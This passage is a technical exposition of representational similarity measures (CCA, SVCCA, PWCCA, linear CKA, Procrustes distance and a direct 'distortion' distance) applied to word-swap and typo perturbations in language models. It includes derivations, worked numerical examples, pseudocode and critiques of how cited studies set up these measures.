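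Using one row per word keeps the two matrices matched, but splitting a word into tokens may still affect its vector. Tsuji and colleagues control for this with a second version of the clean text, in which they split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the misspelled one, for example "y" and "oung". If the typo changes the activations more than this split does, the extra change is harder to attribute to the number of tokens. The control is imperfect because the model's training data may rarely have contained "young" split this way.

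*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) measures the effect of changing only how a word is split into tokens. It takes the 1,000 most common English words, draws 50 random splits of each, and compares the last token's vector under each split with the one from the normal split. It scales both vectors to length 1 before taking the distance, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine and depends only on the angle between them. A study of typos could report the same distance as a baseline.

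### Words before the first change

In a left-to-right model, a swap leaves the vectors before the first moved word unchanged. These vectors raise any similarity score averaged over all tokens, so a late swap will seem to have less effect than an early one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sentence has 20 one-token words and that every vector from the first moved word onwards has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with its original. If words 3 and 4 are swapped, two vectors are unchanged and the average similarity is (2 × 1 + 18 × 0.7) / 20 = 0.73. If words 15 and 16 are swapped, fourteen are unchanged and the average is (14 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 20 = 0.91. The later swap gives a higher average even though the affected vectors change equally in both cases. This effect follows from the architecture and is not an experimental finding.

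This affects comparisons between types of perturbation. At a strength of 30%, shuffling rearranges a stretch of about 38 tokens in a 128-token text. If the stretch is placed at random, an average of 45 tokens come before it, so about 35% of the rows are identical in both matrices. Replacing each token with a probability of 30% leaves only about two tokens before the first replacement, or less than 2% of the rows. Chan and colleagues found that similarity stayed comparatively high under shuffling. Unchanged tokens may explain part of that result, but Chan and colleagues do not report scores that exclude those tokens.

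The simplest solution is to drop the rows before the first change. If the swap and its control start at different places, they will then have different numbers of rows, so it is better to match their starting positions as well. The problem does not arise in BERT.

### Centring and standardizing

Centring subtracts each column's mean from its entries. CCA needs it because correlation measures how values vary around their mean. Without centring, a neuron that is always near 50 would make any two matrices look alike. The correction that Alleman and colleagues use for cosine similarity is weaker, since it subtracts one overall mean from the joined vector. Unless the columns are standardized first, neurons with unusually high or low averages will still raise the cosine.

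The choice of mean to subtract also matters. Suppose a neuron gives 10, 12 and 14 for three words, and 11, 13 and 15 after a swap. CCA centres each matrix on its own mean, so both columns become −2, 0, 2 and the change disappears. If both are centred on a fixed mean of 12, the second column becomes −1, 1, 3 and the shift remains. A distance computed with fixed statistics can detect a swap that shifts every word's activations by the same amount, whereas CCA cannot.

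Standardizing also divides each centred column by its standard deviation, so that neurons with a wide range do not dominate the distance. Alleman and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations over the whole Penn Treebank, which puts all sentences on the same scale. The ten or twenty words of a single sentence are too few to estimate these values reliably. Standardizing also provides a reference point for distortion. If the swapped vectors were unrelated to the originals, each squared difference would average 2, the sum of two independent variances of 1, and distortion would be about √2, or 1.41.

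The statistics used to scale the activations should be computed on the same kind of row as the data. If the rows are words averaged over their tokens, standard deviations computed on single tokens would be too large, because averaging two unrelated tokens halves their variance. The swap and its control should also share one set of statistics, or a difference in scaling could look like a difference in the model's response.

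Rescaling the columns does not affect CCA, but it does affect the dimensionality reduction that often comes first. Alleman and colleagues reduce each matrix to the 400 directions that vary most, and standardizing the columns changes which directions those are. They do not say whether they standardized the activations before this step. For CKA, Chan and colleagues deal with scale differently, by removing from both matrices the five columns with the highest variance in the clean matrix.

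### Words of one sentence are not independent

A matrix built from 8,000 words in 400 sentences contains less information than one built from 8,000 unrelated words, because the words of a sentence share a topic and a style, and attention mixes their vectors. Nastase and Merlo found that the vectors within a sentence were more alike in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra than in BERT, which they take as a sign that the words share more context. However, they did not compare words from different sentences, and in many models all vectors point in roughly similar directions, so some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the sentence.

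A formula from survey statistics illustrates the loss. If a neuron's values for any two of the 20 words in a sentence have a correlation of 0.3, an average over 8,000 words is only as precise as one over 8,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 1,200, independent words. The 0.3 is again invented, and the formula applies to averages, not directly to CCA, but the number of rows a study needs depends on this kind of correlation between words in the same sentence.

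The experimenter should therefore treat the sentence as the unit when estimating uncertainty. To get an error bar for a CCA score, one can repeatedly sample whole sentences with replacement, rebuild both matrices and recompute the score. When fitting CCA on one part of the data and testing it on another, the experimenter should keep all the words of a sentence, and all its swapped versions, in the same part, because different swaps of one sentence are not independent samples.

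## Computing CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Let X be the activation matrix for the original sentences and Y the matrix for the swapped ones, with matching rows and centred columns. CCA correlates the weighted sums Xa and Yb, where a and b are the weights. Each sum contains one number per word.

### From correlation to singular values

The calculation needs only three covariance matrices. Cx has the variances of X's columns on its diagonal and the covariances between those columns elsewhere, and Cy does the same for Y. Cxy holds the covariance of each column of X with each column of Y. With n rows, Cx is XᵀX/(n − 1) and Cxy is XᵀY/(n − 1). The correlation to maximize is:

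corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀCxy b / ( √(aᵀCx a) × √(bᵀCy b) )

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying a by ten multiplies both by ten, so the ratio depends on the direction of a but not its length.

Whitening simplifies the denominator. It transforms a matrix so that its columns are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Multiplying X by Cx^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is the inverse of Cx, does this. With u = Cx^(1/2) a and v = Cy^(1/2) b, the correlation becomes:

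uᵀMv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where M = Cx^(−1/2) Cxy Cy^(−1/2)

M is the cross-covariance matrix of the whitened data. The singular value decomposition M = UDVᵀ gives the vectors u and v of length 1 that maximize uᵀMv. U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and D has the singular values d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If s = Uᵀu and t = Vᵀv, then s and t also have length 1, and uᵀMv = d₁s₁t₁ + d₂s₂t₂ + …. This expression reaches its maximum, d₁, when s and t lie entirely along the first coordinate. The next pair of sums has to be uncorrelated with the first, which rules out the first coordinate and makes the next maximum d₂. The singular values of M are therefore the canonical correlations.

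Alleman and colleagues describe the weights as maximizing the covariance of the two sums, which is correct only if both sums are constrained to have a variance of 1, because covariance then equals correlation. If the weights are not constrained, doubling a doubles the covariance, so there is no maximum. Constraining the lengths of a and b instead gives partial least squares, a different method that favours high-variance directions. The wording did not affect their results, because they used the code in Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which computes correlations and has a separate script for partial least squares.

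### Why invertible linear maps change nothing

Replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix.

1. A weighted sum of the new columns, (XA)a, equals X(Aa), which is a weighted sum of the old ones.
2. A weighted sum of the old columns, Xa, equals (XA)(A⁻¹a), which is a weighted sum of the new ones.
3. The search therefore covers the same set of sums before and after the change, and finds the same maximum. The rule that later pairs must be uncorrelated with earlier ones also concerns only the sums, so every later canonical correlation stays the same too.

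The same argument applies to Y. If A is not invertible, for example because it deletes a column, step 2 fails, some sums are no longer available, and the canonical correlations can fall. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any rotation-invariant measure becomes invariant to all invertible linear maps if the experimenter first whitens each matrix up to scale, making its columns perpendicular and equal in length.

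### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons. In both X and Y, the first column has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The first columns of X and Y have a covariance of 3.6, the second columns have a covariance of 0.2, and all other covariances are zero.

Whitening divides each column by its standard deviation, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The diagonal of M is then 3.6 / (2 × 2) = 0.9 and 0.2 / (1 × 1) = 0.2, and everything else is zero. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries are its diagonal entries, so the canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.2. If Y came from a word swap, we would conclude that the first neuron's values after the swap still predict its values before the swap well, while the second neuron's predict its own poorly.

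Rotating X by 45 degrees replaces its columns x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The new columns each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is −1.5. Neither has a correlation stronger than about 0.8 with any column of Y.

The canonical correlations nevertheless stay the same. Their squares are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which contains the product CxyᵀCx⁻¹Cxy. Both before and after the rotation, this product is diagonal, with entries 3.24 and 0.04. Dividing these by Y's variances, 4 and 1, gives 0.81 and 0.04, so the canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.2. The rotation does increase the average squared distance between matching rows, from 2.4 to about 4.6.

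### Turning the correlations into one score

Two matrices of 768 columns give 768 canonical correlations, and researchers combine them in several ways. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the usual choices for neural networks are the mean and the mean square. Statisticians also use three other summaries, but the survey reports no use of them in work on neural representations.

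| Summary | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.55 |
| Mean square (Yanai's coefficient) | (0.81 + 0.04) / 2 | 0.425 |
| Pillai's trace | 0.81 + 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Wilks' lambda | (1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.04) | 0.18 |
| Lawley–Hotelling trace | 0.81/0.19 + 0.04/0.96 | 4.30 |

Wilks' lambda falls as the matrices become more alike, and the Lawley–Hotelling trace has no upper limit, so neither is convenient as a similarity score. The mean squared correlation is the share of variance in the whitened columns of X that a linear regression on Y explains, provided X has no more columns than Y. It gives less weight to weak correlations, which matters when hundreds of them are close to zero.

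Software defaults can also change the result without the user noticing. By default, the "mean" that Google's code returns averages only as many of the largest correlations as it takes to reach 98% of the total of all the correlations. For example, ten correlations of 0.9 and ten of 0.01 have a plain mean of 0.455, but the code would return 0.9 because the first ten make up almost 99% of the total. A paper that reports a "mean CCA similarity" should therefore specify which correlations the mean includes.

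A statistical test can also decide how many correlations to average. Bartlett's test, which Morcos and colleagues describe but do not use, asks whether the correlations after the first k could have come from random, normally distributed data. Its statistic is:

T = −( n − k − (a + b + 1)/2 + Σ 1/ρᵢ² ) × log Π(1 − ρⱼ²)

Here a and b are the numbers of columns, i runs over the first k correlations, and j runs over the rest. The experimenter compares T with a chi-squared distribution with (a − k)(b − k) degrees of freedom. In the example with k = 1, T is about 4.0 for 100 rows and 1.9 for 50 rows. The 5% threshold is 3.84, so the correlation of 0.2 is significant with 100 rows but not with 50. Morcos and colleagues rejected the test because repeating it for each k takes a lot of computation. The test also treats rows as independent, which is a problem for word swaps because words from the same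 sentence are not independent.

### SVCCA: dropping low-variance directions first

Because whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, faint noise counts as much in the mean correlation as the strongest direction in a layer. Raghu and colleagues therefore apply a singular value decomposition to each centred activation matrix before running CCA, and keep only the leading directions that explain 99% of the variance. If two layers of 200 neurons share 50 strong directions and fill the other 150 with unrelated weak noise, the mean without this step is about 50/200, or 0.25, in a very large sample. With the noise removed, the mean is close to 1.

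Raghu and colleagues tested how many directions a network needs. They trained two image classifiers from different random starts, used SVCCA to find the directions they shared, and restricted a layer's output to the leading ones. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, without retraining. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more of them, whether they were chosen at random or by highest activation. The useful directions were also spread over many neurons. In one layer, 100 well-chosen neurons could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions.

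This is good evidence that a layer can function with a small part of its activation space. It is weaker evidence about how much each step of SVCCA contributes, because both baselines consisted of individual neurons. Keeping the 25 directions of highest variance, without any CCA, would have been a stronger baseline.

Raghu and colleagues give another argument for the SVD step, using three sets of directions. A has 50 dimensions, B has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and C has the same 50 plus 150 that are useful but different. CCA gives the same result for A and B as for A and C, although A represents B well and misses most of C. However, their similarity score doesn't reveal the difference either. It averages over the size of the smaller set, which is 50 in both comparisons, so both scores are 1 even after SVD removes the noise from B. The difference appears instead in the number of directions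 that SVD keeps, about 50 for B and 200 for C. Anyone who reports an SVCCA score should include these numbers.

The 99% rule is also ambiguous. Variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix adds up the singular values themselves. Suppose a layer has one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and ten directions with a standard deviation of 0.3 each. The first direction accounts for 99.1% of the variance, so a rule based on variance keeps only that direction. But it accounts for only 77% of the sum of singular values, so the appendix formula keeps all eleven.

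Dropping directions also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. In the worked example, the first column of each matrix holds 80% of the variance. If we keep only that much, SVCCA compares the two first columns and gives 0.9. Multiplying X's second column by 10 raises that column's variance to 100 and makes it the leading direction of X. It is uncorrelated with Y's leading direction, which is still Y's first column, so SVCCA falls to 0, whereas plain CCA still gives 0.9 and 0.2. Rotating the data doesn't change SVCCA, because the leading directions rotate with the data.

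A word swap can cause a similar problem. If the swap changes which directions vary most, the first step keeps different parts of X and Y, and the score falls even though the discarded parts might have matched. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds shows whether the score difference between a swap and its control depends on the threshold.

### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

PWCCA keeps all the canonical correlations but weights them in the average. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum of X's columns that CCA finds, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. The weight and the score are:

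αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

The dot product hᵢ · xⱼ is large if column j varies strongly along hᵢ. A direction therefore gets a high weight if it accounts for much of the activity of many neurons. In the worked example, h₁ follows the first column and h₂ the second, so their weights are in the ratio of the columns' standard deviations, 2 to 1. PWCCA is then (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2) / 3, or about 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the plain mean.

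Morcos and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for weighting. They first ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. They then compared each group with the layer at other points in training. The first group stayed highly correlated with the layer, while the second soon lost its correlation. The pattern appeared in an image classifier and in two recurrent language models, which read text one word at a time. This supports treating some directions as signal and others as noise, but it does not directly support these particular weights, because Morcos and colleagues chose the groups by correlation rather than by how much of the activations the directions accounted for.

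The other evidence comes from a synthetic test in which Morcos and colleagues generated a matrix of 200 neurons and 2,000 samples, with between 20 and 199 dimensions of signal and the rest noise. They made a second matrix by rotating the signal and drawing new noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean increasingly understated what the two matrices had in common. PWCCA was largely unaffected, and SVCCA was affected less than the plain mean but more than PWCCA.

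The noise in this test was weaker than the signal by design. Morcos and colleagues justify this on the grounds that networks usually keep working without their smallest weights. That is reasonable for a trained network, but it means the test was set up to satisfy the method's main assumption. If the noise had varied as much as the signal, the method's weights could hardly have separated the two.

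The assumption that the strongest directions matter most is more doubtful for word swaps. A layer's strongest directions may mostly reflect word identity, while sensitivity to grammar may lie in weaker ones. SVCCA could discard those weaker directions and PWCCA would give them little weight, so either score could miss a change in them. Examining all the canonical correlations, not only their average, helps detect such changes.

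#### Asymmetry and rotation

The weights come from only one of the two matrices, so PWCCA can change when X and Y trade places. Multiplying Y's second column by 4 in the worked example leaves the canonical correlations at 0.9 and 0.2. PWCCA stays at 0.67 with weights from X, but with weights from Y, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 4 and PWCCA is 0.43. Kornblith and colleagues avoid this by adding the scores from the two directions. In a word-swap experiment, taking the weights from the original sentences is more natural, because the same activations then set the weights for both the swap and its control.

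PWCCA is also sensitive to rotation, unlike CCA and SVCCA. The worked example does not show this because its score stays at 0.67 after the 45-degree rotation. Suppose instead that h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with equal variance and canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, and that X has the columns h₁ + h₂ and h₁. The weights are 2 and 1, and PWCCA is 0.67. After a 45-degree rotation, the columns are (2h₁ + h₂)/√2 and −h₂/√2. The weights are now equal, and PWCCA falls to 0.55, although the rotation has changed neither the information in the layer nor the distances between its rows.

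#### The link to linear regression

The absolute values in the weights cause this sensitivity. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into R², the share of X's total variance that a linear regression on Y explains:

R² = Σᵢ αᵢ′ρᵢ² / Σᵢ αᵢ′, where αᵢ′ = Σⱼ (hᵢ · xⱼ)²

This holds when X has no more columns than Y. Each column of X is then a linear combination of the perpendicular directions hᵢ, and a regression on Y explains a share ρᵢ² of the variance along hᵢ. The squared dot products measure how much of X's variance lies along each direction, so the weighted average of the ρᵢ² is the share explained overall. In the worked example, R² = (4 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.656.

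R² does not change under rotations of X or invertible linear changes to Y. For a word swap, it is also easier to interpret than PWCCA because it is the share of variance in the original activations that a linear map can recover from the altered ones. An experimenter who wants to give more weight to strong directions could report it instead of PWCCA or alongside it.

### How much the summary matters

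*Introduction*, a tutorial for Google's code on notebook.community, applies several of these summaries to the same activations. The activations are from two networks trained separately to recognize handwritten digits, and cover 10,000 images and a layer of 500 neurons in each network. The table's last column gives the results for random matrices of the same size.

| Summary | Trained networks | Random numbers |
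|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same pair of layers looks fairly dissimilar or almost identical depending on how the correlations are summarized, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same summary. Averaging the 20 highest correlations also inflates the score for random numbers, because it keeps only the best matches that CCA found.

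The tutorial calls SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics. Both assume that low-variance directions carry little signal, which the tutorial warns may not hold for some networks. It uses 20 directions because they "explain more than 50% of the variance", but it calculates this figure from unsquared singular values, so the real share must be higher.

### The settings of Alleman and colleagues

To compare the words of 400 perturbed sentences with their originals, Alleman and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which is also SVCCA's first step, to reduce BERT's 768 dimensions to 400. These 400 components kept about 90% of the variance. They call the method CCA, but by the definitions used here it is SVCCA with a fixed number of components. In the shuffling experiment every sentence had at least ten words, so each matrix, with one row per word, had at least 4,000 rows, or ten per component.

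The reduction greatly changes what the score measures. The 368 discarded directions held only about a tenth of the variance, but in plain CCA they would have supplied 48% of the correlations in the mean. However, the 90% threshold is much lower than the 99% that Raghu and colleagues recommend, and the CCA score does not reflect any effect a swap has in the discarded tenth. Distortion does not have this limitation because it uses all 768 columns.

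Using a fixed number of components has the advantage of giving the same number of correlations for every layer and type of swap, but 400 components may hold more of the variance in one layer than in another. Ecco, a Python library for inspecting language models, also uses a fixed number of dimensions for SVCCA, which the user sets.

Alleman and colleagues found no qualitative difference between CCA and PWCCA in their shuffling and phrase-swap experiments. This is reassuring, but the two scores were not very independent because both came from the same word vectors. If both also used the reduced matrices, the reduction had already removed the directions on which they would have disagreed most. Alleman and colleagues do not say whether they computed the PWCCA weights from the original 768 columns or from the 400 components. Because PWCCA is sensitive to rotation, the two choices could give different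 scores.

### Pseudocode

The inverse square roots in the derivation help explain CCA, but a program can compute it without them. The left singular vectors of a centred matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so they are already whitened up to a constant. A second decomposition then gives the canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues describe an equivalent method that starts from QR decompositions, which also give perpendicular columns.

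```
basis(X, share):
    subtract each column's mean from that column
    U, s, V = thin_svd(X)            # s in descending order
    drop every direction with s < 0.000001 * s[1]
    k = smallest k for which s[1]^2 + ... + s[k]^2
        reaches share * (sum of all remaining s^2)
    return centred X, first k columns of U

compare(X, Y, share):                # one row per word, rows matched
    X, Qx = basis(X, share)
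    Y, Qy = basis(Y, share)
    P, rho, R = thin_svd(transpose(Qx) * Qy)
    H = Qx * P                       # one canonical direction per column
    for each column i of H:
        alpha[i] = sum over columns j of X of |H[:,i] . X[:,j]|
    mean_score     = average(rho)
    weighted_score = sum(alpha * rho) / sum(alpha)
    return rho, mean_score, weighted_score
```

With a share of 1, the mean score is plain CCA and the weighted score is PWCCA. With a share of 0.99, the mean score is SVCCA. Alleman and colleagues set k to 400.

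The worked example makes a convenient test. Take four columns of eight numbers:

- p = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)
- q = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)
- r = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- s = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1)

If X has the columns 2p and q, and Y has the columns 1.8p + 0.872r and 0.2q + 0.980s, the program should return correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, a mean of 0.55 and a weighted score of 0.67. A second test multiplies a matrix by a random square matrix and compares the result with the original. All the correlations should be 1, as they were in a notebook.community test on 100 simulated neurons.

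Google's code expects neurons in rows and samples in columns, the opposite of the layout used here, and the two are easy to confuse. The tutorial centres its real activations correctly before the SVCCA step but centres the random numbers along the wrong axis. This hardly matters for random numbers around zero, but the same mistake with real activations could let neurons with high means dominate the leading directions.

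### Nearly redundant columns and regularization

Whitening can amplify trivial differences. Suppose two neurons give the same output x apart from tiny errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a swap changes only those errors. Whitening scales the difference between the neurons up to the same variance as x. The first canonical correlation is then about 1 and the second about 0, so their mean is about 0.5, even though the swap barely changed the layer.

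Such a matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, is very high. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is then sensitive to small perturbations. Computing covariance matrices makes this worse because it squares the condition number. If the singular values span a factor of 10,000, the variances span a factor of 100 million, which is more than the roughly seven digits of a 32-bit number can resolve. Decomposing the activation matrices directly, in 64-bit arithmetic, avoids most of this rounding error.

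In BERT, one column is always redundant. Each layer ends with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token's vector from its entries, then rescales and shifts each column by learned constants. As a result, one weighted sum of the 768 columns is the same for every token. This sum has zero variance, so Cx has no inverse. A program that inverts Cx anyway will either fail or treat rounding error as a direction of the layer. The pseudocode drops such directions.

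Google's code handles the problem by removing neurons with very small activations and adding a small number, epsilon, to the diagonal of the covariance matrices before inverting them. The tutorial and Ecco both set epsilon to 10⁻¹⁰. A value this small helps the calculation finish but does not stop weak noise from counting as much as strong signal.

A larger addition does, and statisticians call the resulting method canonical ridge or regularized CCA. Adding 1 to every variance in the worked example changes the first value from 0.9 to 3.6/5, or 0.72, and the second from 0.2 to 0.2/2, or 0.1. The weak direction loses half its value and the strong one a fifth. But these values are no longer correlations. Comparing X with itself would now give 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 1, so the score needs rescaling to serve as a measure of similarity.

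Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable rescaling, changing the constant that canonical ridge adds to each variance moves the score between the mean square of CCA, the R² of linear regression, and CKA. But they advise against using canonical ridge to explore networks. Choosing the constant by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the score depend on the number of samples, and a constant that predicts new data well does not necessarily make the similarity easier to interpret. If an experimenter uses canonical ridge for word swaps, the swap and its control need the same constant and the same activation scaling, because adding 1 to a variance of 4 has a much greater effect than adding 1 to a variance of 400.

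## Choosing between CCA, CKA and direct distance

Every similarity measure ignores some changes to the activations. CCA ignores any invertible linear map. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores only rotations, reflections (such as flipping every sign) and uniform rescaling. A direct distance ignores none of these changes. The measures also differ in how much more weight they give to strong directions than to weak ones, which matters a lot in language models.

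### Distance and cosine

Alleman and colleagues measure distortion as the root mean square change in the standardized activations, after returning each word's activations to the word's original row. A distortion of 0.5 means that a typical activation has moved by half a standard deviation.

Alleman and colleagues treat a distance near √2 as comparable to drawing the representation again at random, because the squared difference between unrelated standardized activations averages 2. They describe the random draw as coming from a normal distribution with independent columns, but the average is still 2 when the columns are correlated. Correlation only makes the distance vary more from one sentence to the next.

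A random redraw is a lenient reference for a word swap, because the swapped sentence still contains the same words. A stricter reference would be the distance between vectors for the same word in two unrelated sentences. Distortion can also exceed √2, since reversing every sign gives a distortion of 2.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

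If the squared entries of both vectors average 1, distortion equals √(2 − 2cos), so distortion and cosine similarity rank swaps identically. They differ when a swap changes the vectors' lengths. For example, halving every standardized activation gives a distortion of about 0.5 but leaves the cosine at 1.

### Linear CKA and its relatives

CKA first compares the samples within each matrix. If X is a centred activation matrix with one row per word, XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between all pairs of words. CKA is the cosine between this table and the matching table YYᵀ, with each table read as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that avoids building the tables:

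linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

The double bars again mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. For 8,000 words and 768 columns, XXᵀ has 64 million entries and XᵀX only about 590,000. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating the columns of X does not change it because the dot products between words stay the same. Other versions replace the dot product with a different kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two samples. Kornblith and colleagues found that a kernel based on distance gave similar results in most of their experiments.

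Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older and more general form of this idea. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and to compare brains with neural networks. The experimenter chooses a way to compare two samples, applies it to every pair of samples in each matrix, and correlates the two resulting tables, often by rank. With one row per sentence, 400 sentences give 79,800 pairs. The choice of comparison determines what the score ignores. For example, rotation preserves Euclidean distances between samples but can change the correlations between their vectors. In a word-swap experiment, RSA tests whether the sentences keep their relations to one another, so the score would not change if all of them moved together.

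Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after the best rotation of one matrix onto the other. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S, where S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squares of these singular values, so Procrustes distance gives weak directions relatively more influence. For a word swap, Procrustes distance is most useful when compared with the plain distance between X and Y. If rotation removes most of the plain distance, most of the movement was a rotation common to all words. With few rows, however, the best rotation also fits noise. Kornblith and colleagues note that when Smith and colleagues aligned word embeddings from different languages in 2017, Procrustes rotation worked better than CCA.

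### Should a measure ignore scale?

Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues with the argument that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo it. If the activations X become XA and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, their product stays the same, since XAA⁻¹W = XW. On this view, X and XA are the same representation.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that the scale of a direction affects what a network learns. Gradient descent on a linear network converges first along the directions in which the input varies most. If training stops early, or the network has more parameters than it needs, the final solution also depends on the scale of the input. Shrinking a direction a thousandfold preserves its information, but a network trained on the result might make little use of it. Rotating the input does not affect how a linear network trains.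 Rotations also include reorderings of the neurons, which a comparison of separately trained networks should ignore. Distances between activations have also proved useful, for example in transferring the style of one image to another. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, but not all linear maps.

A measure cannot ignore both rotations and the scale of individual columns without ignoring every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling of each column and a second rotation.

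There are examples both for ignoring column scale, as CCA does, and for counting it, as CKA does. Raghu and colleagues found almost perfect SVCCA similarity between batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift their inputs, and the layers just before them. This is the right result if rescaling does not matter. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared their sublayers just after a step that rescales each column. By CKA, attention sublayers were more similar to each other than to feed-forward sublayers. CCA could not reveal this pattern because its scores were the same before and after the rescaling. The pattern was consistent across networks, which suggests that the column scales are not arbitrary, but does not establish that they matter for the translations.

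Neither argument is enough to choose a measure for word swaps, because both concern networks whose weights can differ. A word swap leaves the weights fixed, so a rotation changes the next layer's input just as other linear maps do. CKA's invariance therefore needs as much justification here as CCA's. A direct distance is the better default, and CCA and CKA are useful for narrower questions.

### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

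Kornblith and colleagues also show how closely CCA and CKA are related. Let uᵢ be the values of X's i-th principal component over all the words, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be that component's variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y, and let p be the number of columns in the narrower matrix. Then:

mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ² )

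CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between components of X and components of Y. CCA weights all overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components. SVCCA and PWCCA also favour high-variance directions, but CKA does so symmetrically and without a matrix decomposition.

### Three cases

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, each in its own column, with variances of 100 and 1. Three swaps change them in different ways:

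- A replaces the small feature with unrelated noise of the same variance.
- B replaces the large feature with unrelated noise of the same variance.
- C reverses the sign of both features.

In a large sample, the measures give the following values. The cosines treat all the rows of a matrix as one long vector.

| Measure | A: small feature lost | B: large feature lost | C: signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
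| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA at 99% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Cosine, raw activations | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Cosine, standardized activations | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Procrustes distance per word (raw) | 1.4 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Distortion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last two rows, lower values mean greater similarity. SVCCA keeps only the large feature, which has 100/101 (just over 99%) of the variance. For CKA in case A, the covariances between X and Y are 100 and 0, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001.

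Mean CCA, distortion and the cosine of standardized activations each give A and B the same score, because whitening and standardizing give the two features equal weight. The other measures give the large feature more weight. PWCCA weights the features by their standard deviations, a ratio of 10 to 1. Raw cosine weights them by their variances, 100 to 1, and CKA by the squares of their variances, 10,000 to 1.

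The measures that distinguish A from B are not necessarily better. Suppose the large feature encodes which word is present and the small one encodes the word's grammatical role. A swap that destroyed only the grammatical information would be case A, and the CKA similarity would be 0.9999. An experimenter looking for effects of phrase structure should therefore not rely on CKA alone.

Case C has the opposite problem. It reverses every activation, so the next layer receives a very different input, but CCA and CKA are both 1. Applying the same invertible linear map to every row always leaves CCA unchanged, but it leaves CKA unchanged only if the map is a rotation, a uniform rescaling or both. For example, multiplying the small feature by 10 leaves mean CCA at 1 but lowers CKA to 0.71.

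CKA, like CCA, centres the data, so neither measure changes when the same vector is added to every row. If scrambling the text shifted all of a layer's vectors by the same amount in the same direction, only distortion would detect the shift.

### Small changes look smaller under CKA

Swapping two neighbouring words may change the activations only slightly, and CKA responds weakly to slight changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions placed before a prompt alter a model's activations, gives a bound. If E = Y − X is the change in the centred activations, then:

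1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

The bound depends on the square of the change. For small changes of the same pattern, halving E halves the distance but cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. A CKA of 0.96 thus corresponds to about twice the movement of a CKA of 0.99, although its drop from 1 is four times as large. Cosine and canonical correlations near 1 behave in the same way. Scores of 0.99 and 0.96 can both look almost identical to 1 on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, so it helps to plot 1 minus the score, or the square root of that difference.

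The bound only limits how much CKA can fall, so a large drop in CKA requires a large change, but a large change need not lower CKA at all, as case C shows. *The System Prompt Illusion* therefore goes too far in using the bound to justify CKA as a proxy for the size of a perturbation, though it does note that equal CKA scores do not imply equal activations.

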